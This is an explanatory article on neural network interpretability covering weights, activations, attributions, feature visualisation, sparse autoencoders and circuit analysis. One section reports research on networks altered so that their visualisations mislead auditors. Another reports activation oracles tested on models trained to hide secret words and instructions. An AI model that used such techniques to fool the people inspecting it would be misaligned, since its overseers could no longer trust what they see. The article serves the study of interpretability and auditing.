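# Weights, activations and attributions in neural network interpretability: what each one shows

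## Three things to look at inside a neural network

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The network's builders can read every one of these numbers and still be unable to explain why the network labels one photograph "Labrador retriever" and another "beagle". Interpretability researchers try to explain this, often by turning some of the numbers into pictures.

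Interpretability researchers usually visualise one of three kinds of number. An *activation* is the number that a unit of the network outputs on one particular input. A *weight* is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit feeds into another, and it is the same for every input. An *attribution* is a score, calculated by a stated rule, for how much a source contributed to a target on one particular input. The three can look alike because researchers draw all of them as coloured grids or as lines of varying thickness, but an interpretation that holds for one often fails for another.

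### How one layer feeds the next

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of units, or neurons. To find the output of one unit, the program takes the activations of the layer before, multiplies each by the weight that links it to this unit, adds up the products, and then adds one more learned constant, the bias. For a whole layer at once, this is a single line of algebra:

z = Wa + b

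Here a is the list of activations from the previous layer, W is a grid of weights with one row for each unit in the new layer and one column for each unit in the previous one, and b is the list of biases. Each entry of the result z then goes through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs are the new layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its own a. Researchers say that a unit *fires* when its activation is above zero, and they call the whole computation from input to output the forward pass.

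Without the nonlinearity, two layers in a row would compute W₂(W₁a + b₁) + b₂, which is equivalent to a single layer with weights W₂W₁, so a deep network could do only what a shallow one can. The nonlinearity also makes a network hard to read, because whether a signal gets through a unit depends on all the unit's other inputs.

A small network from the lecture slides of the University of Oxford's *Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates the quantities involved. It takes in a picture of a handwritten digit as 784 pixel values, has two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 16 units each, and ends in 10 outputs, one per digit. It has about 13,000 weights and biases, which stay fixed after training. Each new picture produces 42 new activations, counting the outputs, and 12,960 new products of a weight and an activation. The simplest attributions are calculated from these products.

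### One neuron, worked through

Suppose that a unit has three sources in the layer before and a bias of −0.5. On some input the numbers are these:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Direct contribution (weight × activation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Third | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, and adding the bias of −0.5 gives z = 0.6. Because z is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the unit's activation is 0.6.

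Which source seems to matter most depends on the quantity we look at. The third source has the largest activation, 25 times that of the first. The first has the largest weight, followed by the second. The first also has the largest direct contribution, slightly ahead of the third, while the second contributes nothing. The weights and contributions therefore agree on the top source, but they only happen to agree on this input. If the third source's activation had been 7 instead of 5, its contribution would have been 0.7, the largest of the three, even with the same weights.

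The second source has a weight of −2, so it can strongly inhibit the unit. If it fired at 1, z would fall to −1.4 and the unit would not fire. On this input the source is at zero, so it contributes nothing. A picture of the weights still shows it prominently, which accurately describes how the unit behaves over all inputs but not why it fired on this one.

For a single step like this, attributions can account exactly for the output. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) applies them to the last step of an image classifier, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations in the final hidden layer, plus a bias. If each unit's attribution is its weight times its activation, the attributions and the bias add up to the class score.

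### What kind of thing each one is

In the example, the three objects differ in what they depend on. A weight depends only on training. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes it as the direct effect of one unit on another "in every context in which they appear". The direct effect of the −2 above is always to subtract 2 for each 1 that the source fires, but the subtraction changes the unit's output only if z was above zero beforehand.

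An activation depends on the input, so a different photograph produces a different activation. This limits what any picture of activations can show. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes such pictures as views of how the network handles a single input, and compares looking at them to inspecting one tree at a time when one wants a map of the forest.

An attribution depends on an input, a source, a target and a rule. The table shows the first two. The target matters because "the unit" could mean either z or the output after ReLU. Suppose the second source instead fires at 1, so z is −1.4 and the output is zero. The first source still contributes 0.6 to z, but a small change in it would not change the output, so a rule based on such changes gives it zero credit for the output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018)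 used a rule of this sort, multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises. In the original example, where the unit is firing, that rate is the weight, so the results equal the direct contributions.

Direct contribution also treats a source as doing nothing when its activation is zero. Another option is to measure each source against its usual activation. If the second source usually has an activation of 1, then its activation of zero on this input raised z by 2, making it the most important of the three even though its direct contribution is zero. The arithmetic is correct under either rule, but people have to choose the rule, and doubts about attributions begin with that choice.

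### Neurons, channels, directions and features

Much of the work on these questions concerns InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a 2014 image classifier. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* represents the activations of one of its layers as a cube. Two dimensions of the cube give the position in the image, and the third gives the *channel*, the detector that produced the activation. One channel might respond to floppy ears, and its slice of the cube shows where they appear in the photograph.

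Researchers don't all use the word "neuron" in the same way. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* mostly uses it for a whole channel, but notes that other researchers use it only for one position within a channel. The difference is small for weights, because all positions in a channel share them. It is larger for activations, because each position has its own.

The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A *direction* in that space is a fixed mixture of units, such as 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of another. A single neuron is a direction that includes only one unit. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. This is a working definition, and Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, finds the term surprisingly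 hard to define well. If a feature has to be a property that people can put into words, the definition excludes anything the network represents that people do not understand. But if any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as much a feature as "car".

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often use *feature visualisation*. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the image excites it strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* (2017), explain that one can do this for a neuron at a single position or for an entire channel, and they made most of their images for channels. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) points out, however, that nearly every method in the field relies on inputs that excite a feature strongly. Such an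 image for the worked neuron would keep its inhibitor's activation low, so the viewer would learn little about what shuts the neuron off.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Using feature visualisation, they found that it looks for eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle quality that cats and cars share. They call such a neuron *polysemantic*. Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret, because if one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

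The likely cause is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, a layer of two units can fit only two directions at right angles to each other. It can also fit three directions 120 degrees apart, but then a measurement along one direction picks up -0.5 times the value of any feature stored along another. This interference is tolerable if the three features seldom occur together.

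Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of words and word-pieces. For each word or piece, the transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Every later layer can therefore read directly what an early layer added, so a unit's input may come from many layers back.

### What, how and why

Researchers arrived at the three-way division in stages. In 2017, Olah and his colleagues distinguished feature visualisation, which shows what a network or some part of it detects, from attribution, which studies what part of an example is responsible for the network's response (quoted in Koop's 2021 lecture slides). A year later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* asked three questions: what the network detects, how it assembles those pieces into later decisions, and why it made those decisions. Feature visualisation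 addressed the first question and attribution the other two, although the article concedes that no attribution method was clearly the right one.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) pairs each object with its own question: activations show *what* the network saw, weights show *how* it computes one layer from the layer before, and attributions show *why* a neuron fired. The worked neuron shows why "how" and "why" need separate answers. The second source has a weight of −2, which makes it a strong inhibitor in the unit's computation, but its direct contribution to the unit's firing on this input is zero. In 2018, researchers would have had to answer both questions with the same set of techniques.

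Voss and colleagues explained the scheme by comparing it to ordinary software. Compiling a program turns its readable text into a long string of machine instructions without variable names or comments. People who have only the compiled version can sometimes work out what it does, which is called reverse engineering. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the compiled instructions, the neurons to the variables, and the activations to the values those variables hold during one run. A feature visualisation corresponds to a variable name. Olah later added that the network's architecture, the fixed arrangement of its layers, corresponds to the processor that executes the instructions, and that a variable may correspond to a direction as well as to a neuron.

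Weights are like a program's instructions, which stay the same from run to run, while activations are like the contents of its memory, which change. Nobody can test a network on every possible image, but its weights, like a program's code, are a finite description of what it does on all of them. That makes them worth studying, provided that somebody can learn to read them.

The analogy with software fits less well elsewhere. A polysemantic neuron corresponds to a memory location that holds several unrelated quantities at once, which happens in software but is not the norm. Olah's table also has no entry for attributions. The closest equivalent in programming is probably debugging, when a programmer stops the program and asks why a variable has a particular value. There may be a good answer, but it is not stored in the program or its memory, so the programmer has to decide what would count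 as an answer and work it out.

### Why researchers left most weights alone

Voss and colleagues were surprised at how little attention weights had received, and used a comparison with neuroscience to explain why they matter. If weights are the instructions, one would expect researchers to have started with them. A full wiring diagram of a brain would show which neurons connect to which, but not how strongly, or whether a given connection excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists might find those missing details very valuable, and researchers who study artificial networks already have them in the weights.

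The first layer was the exception. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes the standard example, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 whose makers published pictures of all 96 of its first-layer filters. Each filter is a grid of weights 11 pixels wide and 11 high, with separate values for red, green and blue, so one can print it as a small colour image and see at once that it matches, say, a slanted edge. In a hidden layer, the inputs are other channels, often hundreds of them, rather than colours, and a weight of 0.3 from channel 89 to channel 345 means nothing to anyone who does not know what either channel responds to.

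Voss and colleagues listed that lack of context as the first of three barriers. The second is that the interactions worth understanding often run between neurons in non-adjacent layers, so no single weight represents them. The third is the number of weights. They offered methods for addressing each barrier. The basic one is to show a feature visualisation beside the neuron at each end of a connection.

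With that remedy, interpreting weights depends on interpreting neurons. Olah compares this to reading a line of code such as y = x + 5, which is meaningless until one knows what x and y are. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. Most of the network's weights therefore connected to at least one neuron that nobody could yet identify with confidence. The neuroimaging survey objects that feature visualisations can themselves be hard to interpret, in which case they only move the problem from the weights to the features.

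## Activations: what the network registers in an input

Anyone who can run a network can record its activations, for example that channel 345 of some layer had the value 7.2 near the top left corner of a particular photograph. But the value has no units or label, so a reader can't tell from it whether the network detected an ear, a shadow or something that has no word in English. The only way to find out what channel 345 responds to is to see how it behaves on other inputs. A statement like "the network saw a floppy ear" therefore combines a measurement on one input with a label inferred from others.

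### Ways to label a unit

The simplest method is to run the network over a large dataset and keep the inputs on which the unit was most active. If the top photographs all contain floppy ears, "floppy ear" becomes the label. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes this as possibly the most frequent kind of analysis for neurons in language models. The method has trouble separating features that occur together in the dataset. If most of the floppy ears belong to brown dogs, the top photographs don't show whether the unit responds to the ears or the brown fur.

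Feature visualisation is meant to separate them. At each step, a program adjusts every pixel according to how much a small change in it would raise the unit's activation. In effect it searches for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Pixels that merely accompany the cause in real photographs do not raise the activation, so the program has no reason to draw them.

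The penalty, or some substitute for it, is essential. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that without one the result is mostly noise and fine repetitive patterns, which excite the unit strongly but do not occur in real life. They sort the remedies into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They also suppress genuine edges.
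- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- Learned priors use a separate model of what real images look like. The results are the most realistic, but a viewer may be unable to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the other model.

For most of their own images, they used the second remedy, with 2,560 steps, shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5 per cent. They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies rather than its pixels directly. They found that this made the pictures look much better, but could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also steered it towards particular images.

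A single optimised image can also show just one aspect of what a unit responds to. One InceptionV1 unit produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and his co-authors then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they changed the label to fur texture. They checked this label against real photographs and found it broadly right. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

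### From one unit to a whole layer

Once each channel has a feature visualisation, that picture can replace the channel's number. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls this a *semantic dictionary*. For one position in a photograph, it lists the active channels in order of activation and shows each one's picture, so the reader sees a floppy ear, a dog's snout and some fur instead of a list of numbers. Olah and his colleagues preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them.

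The same article also visualizes all the activations at a position together. It makes one image for the combination at each position and arranges the images in a grid that matches the photograph. This *activation grid* doesn't show how strongly the units fired, so the article includes a second version in which stronger activations get larger cells.

A grid covers one photograph, but *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives an overview of a layer using one million training images. It records the activations at a single random position in each image. The UMAP algorithm then places these million lists, each perhaps 512 numbers long, on a flat surface so that similar lists tend to be close together. The paper divides the surface into cells, averages the activations within each cell, and makes a feature visualisation of each average. In the atlas for a middle layer of InceptionV1,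 one corner shows animal heads. Further down, the images change to fur, then legs, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. The cells also have class labels based on attribution scores.

An atlas can show only activations that occur in its sample, and its layout is sensitive to UMAP's settings. One path across the map leads smoothly from a single person to a crowd, but nobody knows whether the change is equally smooth in the original activation space. A cell's average may also be a combination of activations that no real image produces.

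Text is harder to optimise than images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. For language models, researchers have often used a *sparse dictionary* instead, usually made with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on recorded activations. It rewrites a layer's list of activations, a, as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

There are many more directions d than units in the layer, and training rewards a close match while penalising the use of many directions at once, so most of the f values are zero on any one word. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one of the features that superposition had mixed together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had split up activations in a similar way for images, but its groups applied to only one image, whereas a sparse dictionary stays the same for every input.

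The f values from a sparse dictionary are new activations. They may be better units to label, but someone still has to find out what each one stands for, typically by reading the texts on which it is highest. Gerstner and Schütze also cite four studies from 2025 as evidence that sparse autoencoders do not always do better than baseline methods.

### What the inference assumes

"This unit is active, so the network saw X" relies on four claims:

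1. The unit's activation is high on this input.
2. The inputs or images that people used to label the unit have X in common.
3. The label carries over to this input, so that an activation of this size, on this kind of input, indicates X.
4. The rest of the network uses the activation as a sign of X.

The first is a measurement and is rarely disputed. The second is a human judgement, and the third is a generalisation from the examples that somebody happened to look at. The fourth is unnecessary if "saw" means only that information about X reached this layer, but then the claim doesn't explain anything the network did.

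### Labels that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether a neuron's label carries over from one dataset to another. They used the 768 numbers that the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, produces to represent a sentence. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and recounted events such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

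To see how common this was, they ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and gave annotators groups of ten to examine. Each group contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences picked at random. The annotators did not know whether a group held top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern |
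|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The result for random directions is more troubling, since there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to mean something. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it to BERT placing similar sentences near one another. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't encode that topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the top sentences in each come from a different cluster. Some patterns probably came from the annotators, who varied a lot in how readily they found them.

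Sparse dictionaries need a similar control. A researcher can train a dictionary on a network with random, untrained weights and count how many of the dictionary's entries look meaningful. That network has learned nothing, so any apparent meaning must come from the text, the network's fixed design or the people reading the examples. The count for a trained network is evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds the count for the random network.

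BERT had some directions that kept the same meaning across the four text collections studied. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose through five bands. Within a single collection, this happened for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, against about 1.7 per cent by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, far more than chance would produce, but fewer than one in ten of the trends in any one collection held up in all four.

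All this concerns one language model, and mainly its final layer. Olah and his colleagues thought that many of InceptionV1's neurons, though not all, kept a consistent meaning across images. They had examined photographs across the whole range of activations, not only the top ones, and tried to generate varied images that would activate the same neuron. They also argued that a detector can be useful without being flawless. That seems right, but it means the third claim has to be checked for each unit.

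### Visualisations that mislead

Feature visualisation does not depend on a dataset in the same way, but it can show the wrong feature. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which this happens. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. They add a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit during feature visualisation. A small classifier controls this through a switch made of ReLU units. It can easily tell photographs from the images made by feature visualisation because those images start as noise. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, although on photographs the unit responds only to feathers.

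They did this for every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added a component with a bias negative enough to keep it inactive on photographs. In ResNet-50, another image-classification network, they used this to make the optimised images for all 512 units of one layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

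Such a network would not arise by accident, so these tricks matter mostly when someone audits a model that another organisation made and could have altered. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They reasoned that if the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats throughout the network. On a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, the visualisations scored close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

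They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The evidence is good for the output classes they tested, but they did not test units in the middle layers, which supply most of the pictures in a semantic dictionary. Visualisations of those units might do better because they pass through fewer layers. They still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

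Their mathematical argument applies more widely. Feature visualisation searches for the input on which a unit is most active, and at best also the one on which it is least active. Two units could have the same highest and lowest values, 1 and 0, on the same two images, but on ordinary photographs of dogs one could have an activation of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their visualisations would be identical, so nobody could tell the units apart by looking at them.

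Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Someone who knows only the two extreme inputs and their activation values can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may behave much better. Still, it means that confidence in a visualisation has to come from other evidence, such as photographs at many levels of activation.

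### Neurons with two inputs

Strong examples can miss a neuron's most understandable behaviour even when the dataset is suitable. In many recent language models, a neuron calculates two sums from the residual stream, which Gerstner and Schütze call the gate and the in value. Its activation is

Swish(gate) × in, where Swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, but negative ones become small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. The gate and the in value can each be positive or negative, and the neuron may do something different in each of the four combinations.

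The formula makes some of these combinations hard to find. With an in value of −3, the activation is about −5.3 when the gate is 2, but only about 0.7 when the gate is −2. A researcher who collects the strongest examples will therefore see few or none where the gate is negative.

Gerstner and Schütze ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens (words and word-pieces) and recorded the 16 strongest examples for each combination separately. One neuron in the final layer had output weights that promote the word "again". Its largest positive activations, up to 3.48, occurred when both values were positive and showed no obvious pattern. Its largest negative activations, down to −5.12, mostly came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both values were negative 17 per cent of the time, and the strongest examples in that case were places where "again" was a correct or plausible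 next word, such as after "once". Those activations never exceeded 1.58, so an ordinary list of top examples would have left them out.

The weights alone suggested that the gate value and the in value would usually have the same sign. Gerstner and Schütze had to run the model to discover that the gate value was positive and the in value negative in 67.7 per cent of cases.

### Information that is present but unused

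If the label is right and carries over, the activation contains information about X, but the network might not use it. A common way to look for information is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues also trained a probe, which identified with high accuracy which of the four collections a sentence came from. BERT was not trained to identify a sentence's source, and the probe's success does not show that BERT distinguishes between sources when it does the task it was trained for. Novels and Wikipedia differ in subject matter and style, and a probe can detect any such difference, whether or not the network uses it.

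The doughnut circuit contains an extreme case. When the circuit receives a photograph of a doughnut, the correctly labelled doughnut unit fires, and a probe could easily tell from its activation that the photograph shows a doughnut. But the switch blocks the unit's signal, so it has no effect on the new unit's output.

Activations alone can't establish which sources a neuron uses, so researchers usually change an activation and see what happens. They can *ablate* it, which means replacing it with zero or another reference value, or *steer* the network by adding a vector to its activations. In the worked example, the neuron's activation was 0.6 on the original input. It falls to 0.1 if we set the third source to zero, and to zero if we set the first source to zero instead, so both sources were in use.

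The answer still depends on the replacement value. Setting the second source to 1 turns the neuron off, but setting it to zero changes nothing because it was already at zero, so one might wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. Values far from any that normally occur may also make the network behave in ways that have little to do with ordinary inputs.

Interventions also test the unit rather than its label. If ablating the "floppy ear" unit lowers the score for "Labrador retriever", the score depends on that unit, but it would fall in the same way if the unit actually detected brown fur. Testing the label requires predicting what a change in the input will do.

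*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* includes a test of that kind. In an atlas, the researchers noticed a feature that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's classification changed to "great white shark". They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs for each class, using patches of random noise to check whether merely covering part of the image had the same effect. The patches produced the intended misclassification in about two out of five photographs. Because the researchers changed the photograph rather than the activation, the patches could have affected the classification through something other than that activation. Changing the input in one experiment and the activation in another gives better evidence than doing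 only one.

### Describing activations in words

Researchers have also tried to hand the labelling over to language models. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them, though only for a narrow set of tasks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider mixture of tasks and called them *activation oracles*. An oracle receives a question with some placeholder tokens in it, and after its second layer the program adds the activations at those positions:

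h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation vector at the placeholder, v is the one from the model under study, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its original length. Training used about a million examples: questions about the instructions the model under study had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

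The researchers then tried the oracles on models that keep secrets, including 20 that give hints about a secret word but never state it. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle could not find it by reconstructing the prompt. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, a large improvement on the 4 per cent achieved by the best earlier interpretability method, but an auditor who relied on its answer would still be wrong roughly four times in five. In a test involving hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier interpretability method 52 per cent. Some methods that question the model without looking inside it are also strong, and the oracles matched or beat the best of these on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

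Accuracy is higher on simpler questions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the same procedure to train an oracle for another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On kinds of question absent from its training, the oracle scored 92.5 per cent at identifying languages, 85.3 per cent on news topics and 84.1 per cent at telling singular from plural. Guessing would score 50 per cent. These results are similar to those of a good probe and, like them, show that the information is in the activations but not that the model uses it.

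*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. This means nobody has to supply correct descriptions, but training also doesn't directly reward true ones. The descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training does not make these less frequent.

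False positives can also make the results look better than they are. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* compared fine-tuned models with their originals and counted how often the descriptions contained the right word for each model. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of models for which they were wrong. "Book", however, appeared in 40 per cent of such descriptions for Qwen models, so its appearance for the right model was weak evidence. According to the paper, these false positives explain why "book" and "song" had seemed to work so much better than many other words.

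An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also not good evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. Users cannot rely on an oracle's stated confidence either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence in oracles' written answers does not reflect the signs of uncertainty in their own activations.

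## Weights: how one layer is computed from the one before

A label such as "floppy ear" depends on which inputs someone tried. The weights are the same for every input, but they are hard to interpret except in the first layer.

### Why first-layer weights make pictures

Each unit of a convolutional network takes its input from a small window of the layer before. Its value at position (x, y), before the nonlinearity, is

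z(x, y) = Σ W(i, j, c) × a(x + i, y + j, c) + b

where the sum runs over every place (i, j) in the window and every input channel c. The unit's weights therefore form a block of numbers, as wide and high as the window and as deep as the number of input channels. In AlexNet's first layer the block is only three channels deep, which is why its makers could print the filters as colour images. As Olah notes in his 2020 talk, these weights come with their context supplied. Everyone knows what a red pixel is before looking at the network.

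A hidden unit with a 5 × 5 window and 256 input channels has 6,400 weights. These are hard to display, because a screen has only three colour channels, and hard to interpret without knowing what each input channel represents.

Voss and colleagues solve the first problem without solving the second. They use a form of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to replace the hundreds of channels with three mixtures of channels, which they print in red, green and blue. The resulting pictures show whether a unit's weights have a tidy spatial layout, which is a quick check that it has learned something. They also make some oddities easy to see, such as the horizontal bands that appear in the weights of the last few layers when a network averages over all positions just before classifying the image. The colours are arbitrary, though, so a viewer can see that a unit treats the left of its window differently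 from the right, but not what it responds to on either side.

### Labels at both ends

Labels address the first of Voss and colleagues' three barriers, the lack of context. If we fix one input channel and one output channel, the block of weights reduces to a flat grid, perhaps 5 × 5, which we can draw with one colour for excitation and another for inhibition. We then put feature visualisations of the two channels beside the grid as labels.

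The curve detectors in InceptionV1, the standard example, each respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights that link them to simpler curve detectors earlier in the network. When the two units have the same orientation, the grid of weights between them has strong positive weights along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later unit is therefore excited most when the earlier detector fires at every point along that curve, as it would if short curved pieces joined into a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit at every point. When the two orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the match is better.

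A single grid of weights could fit a wrong label by chance, so it helps to see many together. Voss and colleagues arrange them as *small multiples*, which are little charts drawn in the same way, one for each input or for each pairing of two families of units. Among the curve detectors, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the units. This would be hard to explain if the units were detecting something other than oriented curves.

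These grids are slightly processed because many InceptionV1 units sit behind a bottleneck, a step that reduces the number of channels before the 5 × 5 window. Researchers multiply the bottleneck's weights by the 5 × 5 weights and ignore the ReLU between them.

A bigger concern is which connections get drawn. Voss and colleagues generally chose the largest weights, but a weight does not show how active its source tends to be. In the earlier worked neuron, the third source had a weight of only 0.1 and would have been omitted first, although it supplied 0.5 of the total contribution of 1.1. Real units also have a long tail of small weights, too many to inspect. Voss and colleagues did not know how much of the computation those weights accounted for, but suspected it could be a lot because polysemantic neurons exist.

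Polysemantic neurons can also make a correctly drawn connection look absurd. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, and that the network spreads its signal over several units in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, instead of feeding it to a better car detector. A diagram that labelled each unit with only its main feature would show a car detector exciting dog detectors. Its weights would be accurate, but its labels would omit that the dog units also carry the car signal.

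### Summarising many weights in one picture

Showing the weights of a unit with hundreds of inputs takes hundreds of grids. One way to condense them is to group the weights by position in the window. At each position, the unit has one weight per input channel, and this list of weights is a direction in the space of the previous layer's activations. Voss and colleagues make a feature visualisation of the direction at each position and arrange the images by position, much as an activation grid does for a photograph. For the car detector, the images show car windows in the upper part and wheels below.

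This picture is easy to understand and uses all of the unit's weights at once. It fails where one place in the window responds to several very different things, because a single image has to represent them all. Like other feature visualisations, it also shows little of what inhibits the unit.

NMF offers another summary, and here Voss and colleagues use it together with labels. It approximates a unit's weights by a small number of factors:

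W(i, j, c) ≈ P₁(i, j) × F₁(c) + P₂(i, j) × F₂(c) + …

Each F is a fixed, nonnegative mixture of input channels, and each P is a map of where in the window that mixture excites or inhibits the unit. If a few factors reproduce the weights well, the reader can study a few maps instead of hundreds.

The method works well on an unexpected family of units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in one early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and slowly changing brightness on the other. Olah and colleagues think these units help to find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. For six of them, Voss and colleagues found that two factors accounted for much of the pattern. One factor mixes channels that respond to fine detail, the largest in amounts of 0.93, 0.73 and 0.66. The other mixes channels that respond to smooth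 areas. The first factor typically excites a unit on one side of its window and inhibits it on the other, and the second factor does the reverse. The six units differ mainly in how the two factors are arranged.

Factors can be harder to interpret than the units they replace. Voss and colleagues give the example of boundary detectors, which receive input from high-low frequency detectors facing both ways. Basic NMF puts both kinds into one factor, even though they respond to opposite patterns. Factors also differ from one unit to the next, so researchers have to translate them back into channels to describe a whole network.

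The nonlinearity adds another difficulty because the network applies ReLU to each channel separately, not to mixtures of channels. Suppose a factor is the average of two channels whose values before ReLU are 2 and −2. The network applies ReLU first, which gives 2 and 0, and their average is 1. Averaging first would give 0, which ReLU would leave unchanged. The factor is a useful summary of the weights, but no unit in the network computes it.

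### Rebuilding a circuit by hand

A person can find a plausible explanation in any of these pictures. The strongest test of such an explanation is to build the mechanism it describes and see whether it works. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2021) did this for the curve detectors.

Researchers worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves. Its earliest filters respond to small striped patches and feed units that detect short lines. Those feed units for longer lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape that the next unit detects. The learned circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but many of its units are rotated versions of one another, which reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

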